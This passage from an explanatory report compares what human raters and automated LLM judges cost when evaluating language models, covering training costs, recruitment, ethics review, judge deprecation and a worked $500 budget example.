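At these prices, Astra costs more than crowd workers, and Sol costs about half as much as they do. A judge with 70% agreement saves money only if each of its comparisons costs less than about a sixth as much as a human rating, or 4.8 cents when a rating costs 30 cents. Judging each pair once, in random order, would halve the judges' costs, but Astra would still cost about as much as crowd workers. Higher agreement or shorter reasoning would also help.

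The result changes when only an expert can judge the answers. At the clinicians' rate, an automated judge would save money if it cost less than about $1.47 per comparison, and all the judges here cost far less. But the saving is no use if the judge misses problems an expert would catch. The judges in Rwanda would not have revealed the demographic bias that the clinicians noticed, however many comparisons they made.

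The DPO study used unpaid volunteers, but its 600 judgments would have cost only about $180 at crowdworker rates. Judging summaries of Reddit posts takes no expertise, so money is rarely a good reason to skip human ratings for them.

### How rating costs compare with training costs

Training can cost much less than human evaluation. Dubois and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on A100s, a type of data-centre chip. PPO reached its best results in less than two hours on eight chips, and DPO took less than three hours on four. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a PPO run costs at most $32 and a DPO run at most $24. Together, the two runs would cost less than a quarter as much as AlpacaFarm's human evaluation of one model.

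For models of this size, spending on extra training runs improves precision more than spending the same amount on extra ratings. Under the earlier assumptions about variation between runs, a study with five runs of each method and 600 ratings is more precise than one with a single run of each and 6,000 ratings. At these prices, the first study costs about $460 and the second about $1,860. They would cost the same if a pair of runs, one with each method, cost $405.

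With larger models, training can cost more than rating. If one pair of runs costs $20,000, crowd ratings at $235 are a minor expense, and there is little reason to use an automated judge to save that amount. Expert ratings are a larger expense. At the clinicians' rate, detecting a 55% win rate costs as much as about 128 pairs of the small training runs.

Fair tuning also adds to the cost. Trying six values of β and four learning rates takes 24 DPO runs, which cost up to $576. Having crowd workers judge all 24 models' responses to AlpacaFarm's prompts would cost about $5,800, while using GPT-6.2 Sol as the judge would cost about $430.

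### Costs that price lists leave out

Recruitment can cost as much as a small evaluation. AlpacaFarm offered each candidate $6.50 for a qualification round, which comes to $221 for 34 candidates before fees. The researchers first had to label a shared set of examples themselves to create the qualification test. They later dropped one rater, whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time, and threw out that person's ratings.

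A study with human raters may also need ethics review. Rwanda's national ethics committee exempted the study by Williams and colleagues, and a committee at PATH, the health organisation where two of them worked, confirmed that the study was not human subjects research. Getting even an exemption takes staff time, which a team should allow for before it sets a deadline.

Human ratings also take time to collect. The schedule in AlpacaFarm allowed two weeks for about 20,000 comparisons. An automated judge can return results within hours, and that speed matters more than the price when a team tests a new model every day.

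Automated judging also takes human work that is easy to overlook. Someone has to write the prompt, check that a program can read the verdicts and investigate strange results. AlpacaFarm's ChatGPT raters often returned the verdict that neither answer was better, despite instructions to choose one. The researchers had to make words such as "Neither" less probable and ask for the verdict in a fixed format.

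Checking an automated judge also requires human ratings. The DPO study collected 272 for its main comparison, and at 30 cents each, that many would cost about $82. A second set, to test the prompt chosen with the first, would cost another $82. If clinicians did the rating, each set would cost about $2,500. A team may have to pay this for each new comparison, because a judge's error rates can change from one pair of methods to another. Reported savings of 25 or 75 times don't include any of these costs.

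### What happens when a judge model disappears

A company can withdraw a model used to produce a published result, as OpenAI did in March 2026 with the GPT-4 version used in the DPO paper. AlpacaEval 2's standard judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI lists two shutdown dates for it, 26 March and 23 October 2026. In a forum post, *Deprecation notice*, a user reports that it was already unavailable after the first date.

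AlpacaFarm's evaluator lost four of its 13 raters in January 2024, the year after the paper came out, when OpenAI retired Davinci003, the model those raters used. Davinci003 was also the paper's baseline. Researchers can still compare new models with its saved answers, but they can't generate more.

Newer judge models may not stay available much longer. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-nano, which Karouzos and colleagues used, on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1, which Hahm and colleagues used, on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice.

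Replacing a judge costs little if the researchers have saved the models' answers and the human ratings. With GPT-6.2 Sol, rejudging 20 models on 805 prompts would cost about $360, and checking the new judge against 272 saved ratings would cost about $6. A team that saved only win rates would have to generate new answers and collect new ratings. The old and new judges may still disagree, so a new model's score from the new judge isn't comparable with an old model's score from the old judge. An open-weight judge avoids forced replacement because researchers can download and keep it, but they have to pay for the computer that runs it.

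### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a team has $500 to compare two finished models, and people prefer the new one 55% of the time. The team can use crowd ratings, an automated judge, or both combined with PPI++. Each crowd rating costs 30 cents. GPT-6.2 Sol, as the judge, costs 2.2 cents per pair with reasoning on and the two responses shown in both orders. It agrees with people about 70% of the time. Its errors may be balanced, or they may favour the baseline, so that it picks the new model in 65% of the pairs where people prefer the new model and the baseline in 75% of the pairs where people prefer the baseline.

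| How the team spends $500 | Expected result, balanced errors | Expected result, errors favour baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 ratings | 55% ± 2.4 | 55% ± 2.4 |
| 22,300 judged pairs | 52% ± 0.7 | 47% ± 0.7 |
| 1,400 ratings and 3,570 judged pairs | 55% ± 2.5 | 55% ± 2.5 |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but if its errors favour the baseline, it picks the wrong model with high statistical confidence. The team could not detect this from the judge's verdicts alone. That precision also requires 22,300 different prompts. With only AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts, judging every pair would cost $18, and spending the remaining $482 would not make the estimate of how the models do on new prompts any more precise.

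At these prices, using raters alone is the best choice for a published claim about which model people prefer. Adding the judge makes the result slightly less precise, because the same money would buy more information if spent on ratings. However, adding it also shows how the judge errs on these two models, which may be worth paying for if the team plans to keep using the judge.

For daily development, using the judge alone is usually sensible. Testing a model on 805 prompts costs $18 instead of $242, and the result arrives the same day. Mahadik and colleagues found that the differences between settings can be large. If the judge wrongly favours one setting, the team may develop a weaker model, but a later human study can still show that the model is no better than its rival.

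Combining the two pays off when ratings are expensive or the judge is very cheap. For a given precision, the cheapest combination costs this fraction of what ratings alone would cost:

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_R}}\right)^2$$

Here c_J is the price of one judged pair, c_R is the price of one rating, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts and ratings. With 70% agreement and balanced errors, ρ is about 0.4, and combining verdicts with ratings saves money only if a judged pair costs less than about 4% of the price of a rating. That limit is 1.3 cents per judged pair when crowd workers provide the ratings and 40 cents when the clinicians do.

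At the prices from Rwanda, a team with $10,000 could buy 1,090 expert ratings and get a margin of error of 3.0 points. If it instead bought 1,040 ratings and spent the remaining $460 or so on automated verdicts at 12 cents each, it could judge about 3,900 pairs and reduce the margin to 2.8 points. Reaching that margin with expert ratings alone would cost about $10,800, so using the judge would save about $800, provided it agreed with the experts 70% of the time.
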